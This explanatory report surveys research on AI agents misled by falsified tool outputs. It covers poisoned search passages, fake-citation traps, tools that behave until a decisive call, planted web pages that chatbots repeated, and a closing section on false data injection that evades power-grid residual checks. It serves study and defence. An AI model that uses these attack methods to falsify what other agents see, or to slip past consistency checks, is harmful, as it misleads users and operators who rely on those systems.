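Zhang and colleagues tested two simple fixes on HotpotQA with 30%, 50% or 70% of observations corrupted. Adding a warning to the prompt that tool feedback might be unreliable improved results by 1.4 to 5.7 points. The other fix was a filter outside the model that drew two results independently for every query. If the results shared at least half of their combined vocabulary, the filter passed one to the agent. Otherwise, it returned a message that the search had found nothing.

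| Observations corrupted | Qwen2.5-7B with the filter | Llama-3.1-8B with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.5 | −1.7 |
| 50% | +3.6 | −3.3 |
| 70% | +5.9 | −4.8 |

In the Qwen2.5-7B runs, the filter blocked every corrupted observation, but the gains were small, partly because it also discarded about half of the sound ones. Two results agreed only if both were sound, so with half of the observations corrupted, we would expect the filter to accept about 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of them. It accepted 23%. The filter's success in blocking corrupted results also depends on the two draws being independent.

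Another reason the researchers stress is that an agent needs something to fall back on after it rejects the evidence. They asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions without tools, using three different prompts. With 70% of observations corrupted, the filter raised the success rate by 27.8 percentage points on the 72 questions the model had answered correctly at least twice in these tests. On the 220 questions it had never answered correctly, the success rate fell by 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. The harm on hard questions was not consistent enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance, so they present the pattern as suggestive.

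The three HotpotQA scores show how much a model's ability to answer without the tool could matter. If Llama-3.1-8B rejects a tool that is corrupted throughout a task, it gains only 2.8 points, because it knows so few of the answers. If it rejects a sound tool by mistake, it loses 36.2. It would have to reject about 13 corrupted tools for every sound one to do as well as an agent that trusted them all. GPT-4o would gain 49.9 points from a correct rejection and lose 13.1 from a mistaken one, so it would break even if it rejected nearly four sound tools for every corrupted one.

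## What can an attacker do by falsifying what an agent sees?

The break-even calculation in the last section assumes that a tool's failures are spread randomly across tasks. That is reasonable for errors such as a stale cache or a mislabelled column. When an attacker causes the errors, the tool's overall reliability is a poor predictor of the harm.

Suppose an agent approves 1,000 payments a month, and ten of them account for half of the money. If the agent's tool is 99% reliable and its ten errors are accidental, they put about 1% of the money at risk on average. If an attacker chooses which ten payments to corrupt, the tool is still 99% reliable, but the attacker will pick the ten large ones and put half of the money at risk.

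An attacker can also make the false content plausible and hold it back until the tool has returned several accurate results. If the agent then checks a second source, the attacker may have written that one too.

### Control over the output and nothing else

Security researchers describe an attacker by what the attacker controls, which they call a threat model. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, a study from Imperial College London, assume someone who can alter what tools return but cannot reach the model's weights, its internal state or the developer's standing instructions. If *e* is what the tools would normally return, the attacker replaces it with τ(*e*), and the attack works when the agent *A* answers the query *q* differently as a result:

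A(q, τ(e)) ≠ A(q, e)

*RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injected instructions, places almost the same limits on the attacker, who also cannot alter the user's request.

An attacker who runs the tool has the most power, because they control everything it returns. Zhan and colleagues think the attack is most feasible where agents choose third-party tools based on the tools' descriptions, or where the public can contribute to a document collection. They rate it as moderately feasible against agents that search the web, and least feasible against closed systems with a fixed set of tools.

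The weakest form of this attack requires no access to the tool. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the tools and the services behind them have not been compromised, and that the attacker can only post a comment or send an email that the agent will later read. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) covers the same danger for agents that compile long reports from the web. Such an attacker can't remove true information from the other pages the agent finds, though sometimes those pages contain none.

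### Planted pages that reached real users

BBC technology journalist Germain tried this with a single page. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes writing an article, on a little-visited personal website, that ranked technology journalists by hot dog eating skill and put Germain first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked. According to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. The other chatbots sometimes said the page might be a joke, but adding the words "this is not satire" seemed to make them treat it as serious.

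In March 2026 China's state broadcaster reported a similar test, in which its reporters invented a smart wristband, the "Apollo-9", with features such as quantum-entanglement sensors. They used a commercial service to spread more than a dozen promotional articles about it. China Daily reports that two mainstream AI models began recommending the wristband within hours. Three days later several platforms were recommending it, according to China Media Project (2026). The trade in such services is called generative engine optimisation, and Caixin Global (2026) describes its abuse as a sharply growing risk.

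In an older case, researchers made up a disease called "bixonimania". Smithsonian Magazine reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT all treated it as real, sometimes in response to questions about discoloured eyelids that did not mention the disease. The chatbots may have picked up the claim in training rather than through a search.

All three cases were demonstrations, and the systems were answering questions, not moving money or changing files. The cases show that planting a false claim can take little effort, but not how often it works, since news outlets seldom report failed attempts. The hot dog ranking and the wristband were also easy cases, because no accurate page about either existed to contradict the false claims.

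Planted content may be less effective when it competes with other content. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that Google's AI-written search summaries now cite 38% fewer lists in which a company ranks its own product first. Of the AI answers that did use such a list, 83% left out the company that wrote it. Google's spam policies now also cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, but Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites Cornell Tech research on the difficulty of enforcing such a rule at the source.

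### One poisoned passage in ten

Zhan and colleagues measured how much planted text an attacker needs. Their program intercepted the agent's search results and replaced some of the ten passages in each with false ones that a separate model had written to support the wrong conclusion. The agents then judged whether claims from a fact-checking collection were true. Including a second experiment on false links, the study covers more than 11,000 runs on five models, all from 2024.

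| Poisoned passages out of ten | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| None | 7.9% |
| 1 | 40.2% |
| 3 | 55.8% |
| 5 | 57.9% |

The figures for poisoned results leave out runs in which the agent declined to give a verdict. The first poisoned passage did more damage than the next four combined, even though the other nine passages were untouched. On average, the effect levelled off after three poisoned passages, but the models differed. From three passages to five, DeepSeek-V3 got worse, going from 50.7% to 66.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 43.3% to 36.2%. Qwen2.5-72B was already at 71.1% with one.

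Agents gave wrong verdicts 54.8% of the time when the false passages read like neutral news-agency copy, 42.4% when they sounded authoritative and 36.9% when they read like rumour. Zhan and colleagues had expected formal, citation-heavy writing to mislead the most. They suggest that training has made models less likely to accept openly persuasive text. If so, a filter that flags a suspicious tone would miss the most harmful passages.

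An attacker might also get agents to reject true claims by making them sound uncertain. The researchers worded the same claims with hedges ("results suggest") or with confidence ("results prove"). Agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of the hedged true claims and 6.8% of the confident ones, while hedging made almost no difference to how often they accepted false claims. This result is much weaker than the others and could easily be due to chance. The percentages for the individual models imply about ten wrong rejections of hedged claims and five of confident ones, and the whole increase comes from Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.

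### Links that lead nowhere

False content can waste an agent's time without changing its beliefs. In the second experiment, agents reviewed the research on a topic by searching a frozen copy of a real citation database with 9,878 papers. The researchers added fake papers whose reference lists led to other fake papers and eventually back to the start. Each agent had ten tool calls, and most of those that entered such a loop spent 44% to 73% of their retrieval steps on fake papers.

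Careful readers check a source by following its references, so an attacker who controls the links can mislead an agent that does the same. Defenders can exploit this weakness too. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) describes a way to lure attacking AI agents into decoys and dead ends. In tests, it cut the agents' success by up to 91% and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive. The decoys use deceptive prompts, so their effect may not come from false data alone.

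In the table, an "engaged" run is one in which the agent opened at least one paper and followed at least one reference list.

| Model | Wrong verdicts with half the passages poisoned | Entered a trap, all runs | Entered a trap, engaged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 5.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% | 95.6% |
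| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% | 98.0% |

Llama-3-70B looks by far the safest against traps, with a rate of 5.6% over all runs. But it was engaged in only 8 of its 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those 8. In the rest, it usually searched at most once and answered from what it had. Zhan and colleagues therefore regard it as untested. An owner who chose it for its low overall rate would get no protection on work that required following references. Counting only engaged runs also doubles the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These corrected rates may be somewhat too high, though, because an agent that enters a trap and follows the fake references appears to count as engaged for that reason.

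Zhan and colleagues conclude that resistance to false content does not predict resistance to false links. They trained a statistical model to predict whether one kind of attack would succeed from features of a run, such as hedging words and the number of tool calls, and then applied it to the other kind. It scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, where 0.5 is chance. This is good evidence that the two attacks work through different mechanisms, but the test doesn't compare the agents' models with each other. In the engaged runs, the two models least misled by false passages were also the two that entered the fewest traps. With only five models, one of them hardly tested, it is still unclear whether models that are more vulnerable to one attack tend to be more vulnerable to the other.

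The researchers repeated both experiments on five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With half of the passages poisoned, wrong verdicts averaged 42.5%, down from 58.4% for the 2024 models. The newer models still entered 72.7% of the traps, the same as the older models' average excluding Llama, but wasted fewer steps inside them (36% against 54%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of wrong verdicts, 26.3%, but still entered 58% of the traps, so a model that does well on poisoned text should still be tested on traps.

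Two simple defences stopped the traps completely in a small trial, but with serious drawbacks. One was a prompt telling the agent to scrutinise tool outputs, and the other was a filter that rejected text a language model scored as improbable. The prompt cut the success rate of poisoned passages from 41% to 14%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 83% to 54%. If preventing a wrong verdict is worth as much as completing a task, the prompt does more good than harm only when attackers poison more than about half of all tasks.

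### A tool that behaves until the decisive call

In the experiments above, the false content was there from the start. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who runs the tool and has it behave normally while the agent tries it out. Its benchmark, TRUST-Bench, has 1,970 episodes adapted from existing agent tasks. In each, an agent makes three trial calls and then proposes a final action, which a defence must decide whether to execute or refuse. A malicious tool does harm only if the final call matches a hidden condition, for instance an export with cross-checking turned off. The safe counterpart has the same interface and task, but its final call keeps the safeguard in place.

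The matched safe episodes make it possible to count false alarms, and the scoring penalises them. If *A* is the percentage of malicious calls that the defence accepts and *R* the percentage of safe calls that it refuses,

score = 100 − 2A − 1.5R, with a minimum of 0.

A defence scores zero if it accepts everything or refuses everything. Because *A* and *R* are percentages of separate groups, the weights 2 and 1.5 make an executed attack a third worse than a refused safe call only if malicious and safe calls are equally common. If 1% of calls were malicious, the formula would suit an owner who considers one executed attack about 132 times as bad as one refused safe call.

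Yan and colleagues' defence, VISTA-Guard, turns the trial calls into a short record of warning signs, such as mismatched identifiers. A language model trained on other episodes from the benchmark then estimates the risk from this record and the settings of the proposed action.

| Defence | Malicious calls accepted | Safe calls refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard with Mistral-7B | 4.2% | 5.0% | 84.2 |
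| VISTA-Guard with Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 18.8% | 62.6 |
| Word-frequency classifier, same record | 9.1% | 17.7% | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 as a judge, without training | 22.2% | 80.4% | 0 |
| ToolShield, an existing defence | 100% | 0% | 0 |

GPT-5.4 refused 77.8% of malicious calls but also 80.4% of safe ones, so it could not tell them apart. ToolShield looks for calls that are dangerous in themselves, and these attacks contain none. Neither was trained on the benchmark, which puts them at a disadvantage to the methods in the top three rows.

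The score of 84.2 is the best of six versions of VISTA-Guard, and it ranged from 60.8 to 100 depending on which episodes the researchers held back for testing. On kinds of tool absent from its training, VISTA-Guard accepted 2.4% of malicious calls but refused 25.5% of safe ones, for a score of 56.9. The word-frequency classifier scored 50.3 on the same test, so most of VISTA-Guard's performance on new tools did not require a language model. If 1% of calls were malicious, about 16% of VISTA-Guard's refusals would be correct on familiar tools and about 4% on new ones.

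The benchmark's attackers also leave traces that a real one might avoid. In Yan and colleagues' worked example, a document editor returns inconsistent checksums (short codes that reveal whether data has changed) in two of the three trial calls before the agent proposes to export a shared file. VISTA-Guard refuses the export largely because of those inconsistencies. Without them, the defence would have only the proposed action to judge. Given only that information, the Llama version refused 89% of safe calls. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they built the episodes themselves and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

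### Why filters for hidden instructions miss false data

Most existing defenses for agents are meant to stop injected instructions. Some developers train the model to ignore commands in tool outputs, and others run a classifier that looks for text resembling a command. Others use a second model to check whether the agent's next action still serves the user's request.

None of these would catch the false notice about the payment address, because an agent that believes it still appears to be doing the user's task. Making the classifier stricter wouldn't help, and classifiers of this kind already flag about a fifth of harmless tool outputs at their default settings, according to *Passing the Test You Trained On*.

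Choi and colleagues compared injected instructions with a particular kind of false data, in which an outsider's text passes for trusted information from the tool itself, such as the name of a comment's author. Against leading defences, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while the false data succeeded up to 50% of the time. The researchers also misled several widely used commercial agents this way and reported the flaws to the agents' makers before publishing. Asking the user to confirm each action did not reliably help, because the agent's explanation relied on the same false data and made the action look sensible. The 50% figure is the worst case for this kind of false data, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary false claims on a web page mislead agents.

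*RAISED* sets the goal that a defended model should behave as though the attacker's inserted text were absent. That works for a command hidden in an email, since the email still makes sense without it, but not when false text replaces information the agent needs. In the store example from the first section, the false name replaced the true one, so an agent that ignored it would have an amount but no store.

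Choi and colleagues find more promise in defences that track where each piece of data came from and restrict what untrusted data may influence. A rule that no outside message can change a payment address would stop the false notice whether or not the agent believed it. But someone has to write detailed rules for every kind of action, and the rules depend on knowing which sources to trust. If the attacker runs a tool on the trusted list, as in TRUST-Bench, the false data is labelled as trusted.

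## Does asking or training an agent to check its tools help?

Asking an agent to check its tools helps a little on average, though the effect varies widely between models and sometimes disappears partway through a task. Training has helped even less so far. The largest gains come when the agent checks a tool's output against evidence that the tool's fault hasn't affected.

### A warning about a broken calculator

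Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five models 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator's output. In the version with a broken calculator, the output had a wrong digit, extra or missing digits, or the wrong sign. The models often copied the wrong answer and made up reasoning to justify it.

The researchers then warned the models that the tool could be wrong and asked them to verify its output. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy with the broken calculator from 46% to 81%, and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were already right 86% and 93% of the time, and gained two or three points. Confidence scores and a checklist worked about as well as the warning. But the researchers computed the scores from the true answers and based the checklist on the errors they had planted, which isn't possible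 when the fault is unknown.

In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject each output, and half of the outputs were correct. When the models did not reason step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 79% to 86% and GPT-4's from 92% to 95%. Without a warning or other cue, the smaller models, GPT-3.5 and Command-R, mostly erred by accepting wrong outputs. With one, they mostly erred by rejecting correct outputs, so part of the effect was that they rejected outputs more readily.

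Arithmetic is an easy case because a model can check a sum by doing it again. Sun and colleagues also collected real mistakes by a simulated household robot's object-recognition system and movement planner. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro saw the camera image and had to accept or reject the outputs. The warning raised Gemini's score on the movement planner from 49 to 55 when Gemini answered without step-by-step reasoning. In the other seven comparisons, the warning changed the score by two points or less.

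### The same request in the middle of a task

Kraishan tested a similar request on agents working through tasks with several steps, adding a line to the prompt that asked two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. Detection rose by 0.6 percentage points in the standard version and 2.5 points in the reasoning version, and both changes could easily be chance. Most of the faults were loud errors, which agents already noticed about nine times in ten, so there was little room for improvement. Quiet errors left more room, but their detection rate went from 60.6% to 59.6%. False alarms and recovery didn't change either.

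Kraishan's explanation is that Sun and colleagues asked their models to judge a single output, whereas these agents had to notice a problem while carrying out a plan. The wording may also matter, because the calculator prompt included a warning that the tool was sometimes wrong, while Kraishan only asked agents to compare the output with what they expected. An agent looking up a share price may not have a precise enough expectation to notice that a figure is 20% too high. The test also covers only one model family.

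If the plan gets in the way, making checking a separate step might help. *FALCA* (2026) describes a search agent with a second component that periodically tries to refute the agent's candidate answers and lists the requirements they don't meet. Adding this component raised the average score on five search benchmarks from 51.8 to 55.5 with the same underlying model. The benchmarks had no planted errors, so the gain shows that refutation helps a search agent in general, but not how many false outputs it would catch.

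### Three prompts and their side effects

Yang and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off. They added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models and tested each with corrupted outputs and with correct ones:

- *Compare* told the agent to compare the central claim in the output with what it already knew and with the constraints of the task.
- *Verify* told it to make one substantially different check if the output conflicted with what it knew, such as a search aimed at another source or a new way of doing the calculation.
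- *Disclose* told it to tell the user about conflicting claims and explain which one it had used.

The table shows the average change in percentage points on the same questions. Without an added instruction, the adoption rates were 75.4% for search, 39.0% for the sub-agent and 40.2% for the code executor.

| Tool | Instruction | Adoption of corrupted outputs | Accuracy with correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
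| Web search | Compare | −5.3 | −3.3 |
| Web search | Verify | −4.0 | −0.1 |
| Web search | Disclose | −2.9 | −0.9 |
| Sub-agent | Compare | −9.8 | −4.5 |
| Sub-agent | Verify | −4.0 | +1.8 |
| Sub-agent | Disclose | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Code executor | Compare | −9.0 | +0.2 |
| Code executor | Verify | −9.8 | +0.1 |
| Code executor | Disclose | −1.6 | +0.1 |

Compare reduced adoption the most in search and in the sub-agent test, but it also lowered accuracy when the tools were working. Nearly all of the loss in search came from one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The planted answer reached this model in only 204 of 418 runs under Compare, against 381 under Verify. The model probably answered many questions from memory without searching, so it would have missed correct results as well as false ones.

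With the sub-agent, the trade-off was sharpest for novels, where Compare cut the adoption of false claims from 33.0% to 11.4% but lowered accuracy with correct reports from 60.0% to 49.5%. The same pattern would appear if the agents had passed on fewer of the sub-agent's claims, whether true or false. Over all the documents, Compare lowered accuracy with correct reports by 4.5 points and the adoption of false claims by 9.8 points. If losing a true claim is as bad as passing on a false one, Compare is worth using only when more than about 31% of the reports are false (4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 9.8)).

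Verify had no such drawback on average, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. It worked best in arithmetic, where an agent can check the tool's result by doing the sum itself. In the search test, a new query would usually bring back the same false claim. Verify might do better on the real web if other pages have the right answer.

The averages hide large differences between models. With the code executor, Verify cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption rate from 60.4% to 31.3% but GPT-5.4 mini's only from 48.8% to 41.3%. Compare helped the mini model more, cutting its rate to 23.7% and the nano model's only to 53.3%. Neither instruction helped Gemma 4 31B with the executor. Anyone using such a prompt therefore has to test it on their specific model.

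Disclose hardly changed how often the agents adopted false claims, but the adoption rate is a poor measure of how much it helps. An answer that contains the false claim with a clear warning still counts as adoption, even though the warning leaves the user better off.

### Labels on search results

A search provider could instead attach a warning to each result. Yang and colleagues labelled the falsified results with a source (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X) or a reliability rating, and told the agents to take the labels into account. The "low" reliability label was the most effective, reducing adoption by 4.0 points on the same questions, but agents still adopted 70.3% of the false answers that carried it. They adopted 74.9% of those labelled "high", about the same as with no label. When the agents weren't told to consider the labels, no label had a reliable effect.

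The labels may have had a weak effect partly because every result in a search carried the same label and supported the same false answer. The agent had no better-rated result to choose, so its only alternative was its own memory. Labels might have a stronger effect when they distinguish a good source from a bad one.

The experiment also can't show how the labels would affect an agent's use of correct results, because the researchers labeled only falsified ones. An agent that learned to discard everything marked "low" would lose true information whenever the provider gave a correct result that rating. The provider also needs some evidence about reliability before it can assign a useful label.

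### Further training

Yang and colleagues also tried to train the habit into three models, using four methods. The first had the models imitate 194 successful runs with correct search results. The second added 64 runs in which an agent had resisted a false result. The third, preference training, used 327 pairs of responses, each pair responding to the same false result, and taught the models to prefer the response that resisted it. The fourth, reinforcement learning, rewarded correct answers to 452 questions, each with both correct and corrupted results.

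Each cell of the table gives the change in adoption of false results, then the change in accuracy with correct results, both in percentage points.

| Training method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, correct results only | −1.2 / −1.2 | +12.1 / −11.0 | −6.1 / −7.2 |
| Imitation, with resisting runs | −4.5 / −2.2 | +9.7 / −8.9 | +4.4 / −3.6 |
| Preference training | −4.8 / −1.7 | −1.4 / −0.7 | −1.1 / −0.2 |
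| Reinforcement learning | −2.5 / −0.7 | +2.4 / +0.2 | +0.8 / 0.0 |

Imitation made GPT-OSS-20B worse on both measures. All the imitated runs came from Qwen3-30B, and copying another model's style may have disrupted behavior that worked. Preference training was the only method that lowered adoption in all three models without a clear loss of accuracy, but for two of them the drop in adoption is small enough to be due to chance.

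A fifth method, in which Gemma 4 12B learned from a teacher model's word-by-word probabilities, made the model worse. Its accuracy when tool results were correct fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and adoption rose slightly.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, had similarly modest results with a purpose-built reward. Their 4-billion-parameter model received search results that mixed supporting evidence with false statements and injected instructions. The reward was +1 for a correct answer that used none of the bad material, −1 for using any of it, and 0 for other failures. After training on 1,170 examples, the share of test answers containing bad material fell from 72.6% to about 69%, which wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The model performed as well as before on clean questions.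 The 72.6% isn't comparable with Yang and colleagues' adoption rates, because it counts false phrases anywhere in the model's final turn, including its reasoning. About 85% of the untrained model's answers were still correct.

Training agents on false search results can also make them distrust outside sources. In *SOAR* (2026), researchers corrupted some of the search results used in training, on questions that the model could answer from memory. Agents trained with existing methods learned this distrust and began to invent evidence more often. The rate of invented evidence rose by 2.15% for one such method, Search-R1, and by 0.33% for the researchers' own method. If an agent is rewarded when it ignores search results, it may learn to ignore correct ones too.

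Training has worked much better for errors that an agent can see. Kraishan cites a project called PALADIN, which trained agents on tool calls that failed to execute and raised their recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. After a failed call, an agent mainly has to learn what to do next, but to handle quiet errors it must first learn which outputs to doubt, and a few hundred examples may not be enough to teach that.

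### Steering the model's internal activity

*Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Yang and colleagues averaged the difference between a model's internal activity after corrupted executor outputs and after correct ones. They added a multiple of that average to the model's activity while it worked on 100 new arithmetic problems. If the difference represents suspicion, adding it should make the model more suspicious.

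| Model | Strength | Adopted the wrong number | Right despite a corrupted output | Right with a correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 58% | 23% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.25 | 45% | 29% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 3% | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 46% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1 | 31% | 27% | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 28% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.25 | 25% | 7% | 99% |
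| Gemma 4 31B | 1 | 23% | 10% | 24% |

With a light push, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer wrong numbers and gave more right answers when tool outputs were corrupted, and it lost no accuracy when they were correct. With a strong push, its adoption rate was 3%, but that figure is misleading on its own because the model had nearly lost its ability to answer. GPT-OSS-20B adopted fewer wrong numbers with the push at full strength, but mostly because it failed more often to finish with a usable answer (41% of runs, up from 23%).

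Gemma's results don't fit the idea that the difference represents suspicion. When the researchers subtracted half of the difference instead of adding it, Gemma's accuracy with corrupted outputs rose from 17% to 36%, while its adoption rate hardly changed.

### A second attempt instead of a check

An agent that gives a better answer after checking may have benefited from the instruction to check, or just from having another try. Tao and Yin designed their benchmark, ToxicBench, to separate these two effects. Its main set has 118 data-analysis tasks over small tables. Each agent does every task twice, once with correct tool outputs and once with a planted error, and the tables themselves stay unaltered.

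The benchmark also records how an agent reached a wrong answer. In *blind adoption*, the agent gave the planted answer without mentioning a problem or gathering new evidence. In *adoption after checking*, it gathered relevant new evidence but still gave the planted answer. With a GPT model in three scaffolds, agents got 92% to 99% of tasks right when tool outputs were correct and 59% to 67% when there was a planted error. Blind adoption occurred in 27% to 53% of runs that received a corrupted output.

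Tao and Yin then compared four procedures using Claude Haiku 4.5. In the first, the agent did the task once. In the second, it did the task twice from the beginning, and the second answer counted. In the third, the agent received its first answer on the second attempt as an untrusted claim to check against the data. The fourth, a guarded version, also gave the agent a checklist on both attempts, covering things such as units, filters and labels.

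| Procedure | Right with a planted error | Right with sound outputs | Average time with a planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 99% | 16.9 seconds |
| Two plain attempts | 100% | 99% | 35.9 seconds |
| Second attempt checks the first answer | 90% | 92% | 33.6 seconds |
| Guarded version | 97% | 98% | 39.8 seconds |

The plain second attempt did at least as well as either form of explicit checking. It took about twice as long as a single attempt, and the guarded version took even longer without doing better.

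The 90% and 92% scores for checking the first answer are probably too low. When people graded a separate set of runs on 20 tasks, they found this procedure right every time with a planted error, while the automatic scorer had given it 80%. They also scored two plain attempts at 100%, the guarded version at 95% and a single attempt at 80%. So explicit checking isn't clearly worse than trying again, but these results don't show that it is better.

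The second attempt did so well partly because the software corrupted only the first suitable output and left later ones intact. Repeating the task therefore gave the agent an independent check, even though nobody had asked it to check anything.

Retrying doesn't fix an error that will recur. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failures, a blind retry fixed none of 16 errors that the researchers had not injected, while a check with access to the evaluator's answer key fixed all 16. No agent has such a key in practice, but the comparison shows how much the result can depend on the information available to the check.

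### When the check returns the same error

Tao and Yin tested the role of evidence directly, using 24 questions about three public tables on penguins, cars and bicycle hire. Claude Haiku 4.5 first received a completely corrupted result and got all 24 questions wrong. It then either started again without seeing its earlier work (a retry) or reviewed that work. In both cases it received a fresh tool result, either sound or corrupted in the same way. Tao and Yin ran each combination twice per question.

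| Fresh result | Retry | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 48 of 48 right | 47 of 48 right |
| Corrupted | 0 of 48 right | 0 of 48 right |

Whether the final answer was right depended almost entirely on the quality of the fresh result, and hardly at all on the choice between retry and review. All the prompts included a general warning that tool outputs might be inaccurate, much like the one that helped with the broken calculator, but it didn't prevent any wrong answers when the fresh result was corrupted.

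The agents could have done better, because only the requested figure was corrupted. If the tool gave a false average, an agent could have asked for the total and the row count and divided to get the correct one. No run with a corrupted fresh result made a successful query of this kind. A useful instruction may therefore need to name the evidence to fetch, not just tell the agent to be careful.

If a fault that corrupts one output also corrupts the follow-up with probability *c*, repeating the call can correct at most a fraction 1 − *c* of the errors, however carefully the agent compares the results. In the four-way comparison, *c* was 0 and two attempts were enough, but with the corrupted fresh results, *c* was 1 and repeating the call was useless.

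In a larger set of 1,572 runs, Tao and Yin let the software corrupt later outputs too, with a probability between 25% and 100%. In 101 cases, the agent checked a wrong output and still adopted it. Every relevant check had returned corrupted evidence in 78 of those cases. In the other 23, at least one check was unaltered, but only one of those could be matched automatically to the right answer. So most of these agents hadn't ignored a clear correction, and an evaluation that gave them credit for checking would have missed that the checks were uninformative.

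The same limit applies when a separate model does the checking. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive in New York. The archive held 4,772 matching documents for 1920, but a search tool fetched only 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". Jeffries wrote 30 false answers based on misleading text like this, such as a claim that the archive held exactly 20 documents. Three verifier models accepted them in all 90 judgments. When the tool's text included the missing facts, the same models rejected them in all 90.

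Jeffries also took 46 false answers that agents had actually written and varied the question and the evidence. The table shows how often the verifiers accepted these answers.

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | With the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported by the output? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking the verifiers the harder question of whether an answer was correct made no difference when they had only the tool's text. Giving them the missing facts helped by itself, but they rejected all 46 answers only when they had those facts and were also judging correctness. Every answer was false, so this doesn't show how many correct answers the same verifiers would have rejected.

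## What can automatic consistency checks catch, and what must they miss?

An ordinary program can check every tool output before the agent reads it, without using a language model. It can test whether a price is positive, whether a total matches its parts, or whether two sources agree. Such checks catch errors that break a rule or contradict other data, but they can't catch a false output that is consistent with everything they check it against. Engineers who work with sensors encountered this limit long before AI agents existed, and it has been proved for one kind of system.

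### Predicting the next reading

A control system has no direct way to check whether a sensor is right, so it often uses a *filter*, a program that predicts the next reading from earlier readings and a model of how the system behaves. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the *residual*. Even a working sensor is a little noisy, so the program raises an alarm only when the residual is too large to come from noise alone.

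A common rule sets the limit at three standard deviations of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, a healthy sensor exceeds the limit in 0.27% of readings, or about one in 370. At ten readings a second, that is one false alarm about every 37 seconds.

The same rule misses most small errors. The table shows how often the rule flags a reading that a fault has shifted by a fixed amount.

| Shift, in standard deviations of the noise | Readings flagged |
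|---|---|
| 0 (healthy sensor) | 0.27% |
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 84% |

The shift has the same role here as d′ did for agents, and moving the limit to reduce misses increases false alarms, and vice versa. A slow drift can go undetected even if it eventually becomes large, because the filter bases its predictions partly on readings that have already drifted.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by having the program wait until three readings in a row exceed the limit. A healthy sensor would then cause a false alarm about once in two months, provided the noise in each reading is independent, and a shift of four standard deviations would still usually trigger an alarm within a second. This works because noise changes from one reading to the next while the fault stays. An agent rarely has that advantage, because repeating a query may return the same error.

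### Errors that leave the residual unchanged

In a power grid, a control centre collects readings from many meters and works out the state of the whole grid from them. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the calculation with a linear model:

z = Hx + e

Here *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* is the list of unknown quantities the centre wants to estimate, and *e* is measurement noise. *H* is a table of numbers that gives what each meter should read for any *x*, based on the layout of the grid and its lines. The centre finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings and calculates the residual, z − Hx̂. If the overall size of the residual exceeds a threshold, the centre concludes that some readings are bad. It sets the threshold to give an acceptable false-alarm rate.

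Suppose an attacker adds false amounts to the readings, and these amounts have the form H*c* for some list of numbers *c*. The best fit then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two H*c* terms cancel, so the attack doesn't change the residual. The check gives the same result as before, even though the estimate is now wrong by *c*. The proof holds for *c* of any size.

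In an invented example of such an error, two power lines carry 60 and 40 megawatts from a substation. Each line has its own meter, and a third meter measures the total.

| What the attacker does | Line A | Line B | Total | Do the readings add up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 100 | Yes |
| Raises A | 80 | 40 | 100 | No |
| Raises A and the total | 80 | 40 | 120 | Yes |
| Raises A and lowers B | 80 | 20 | 100 | Yes |

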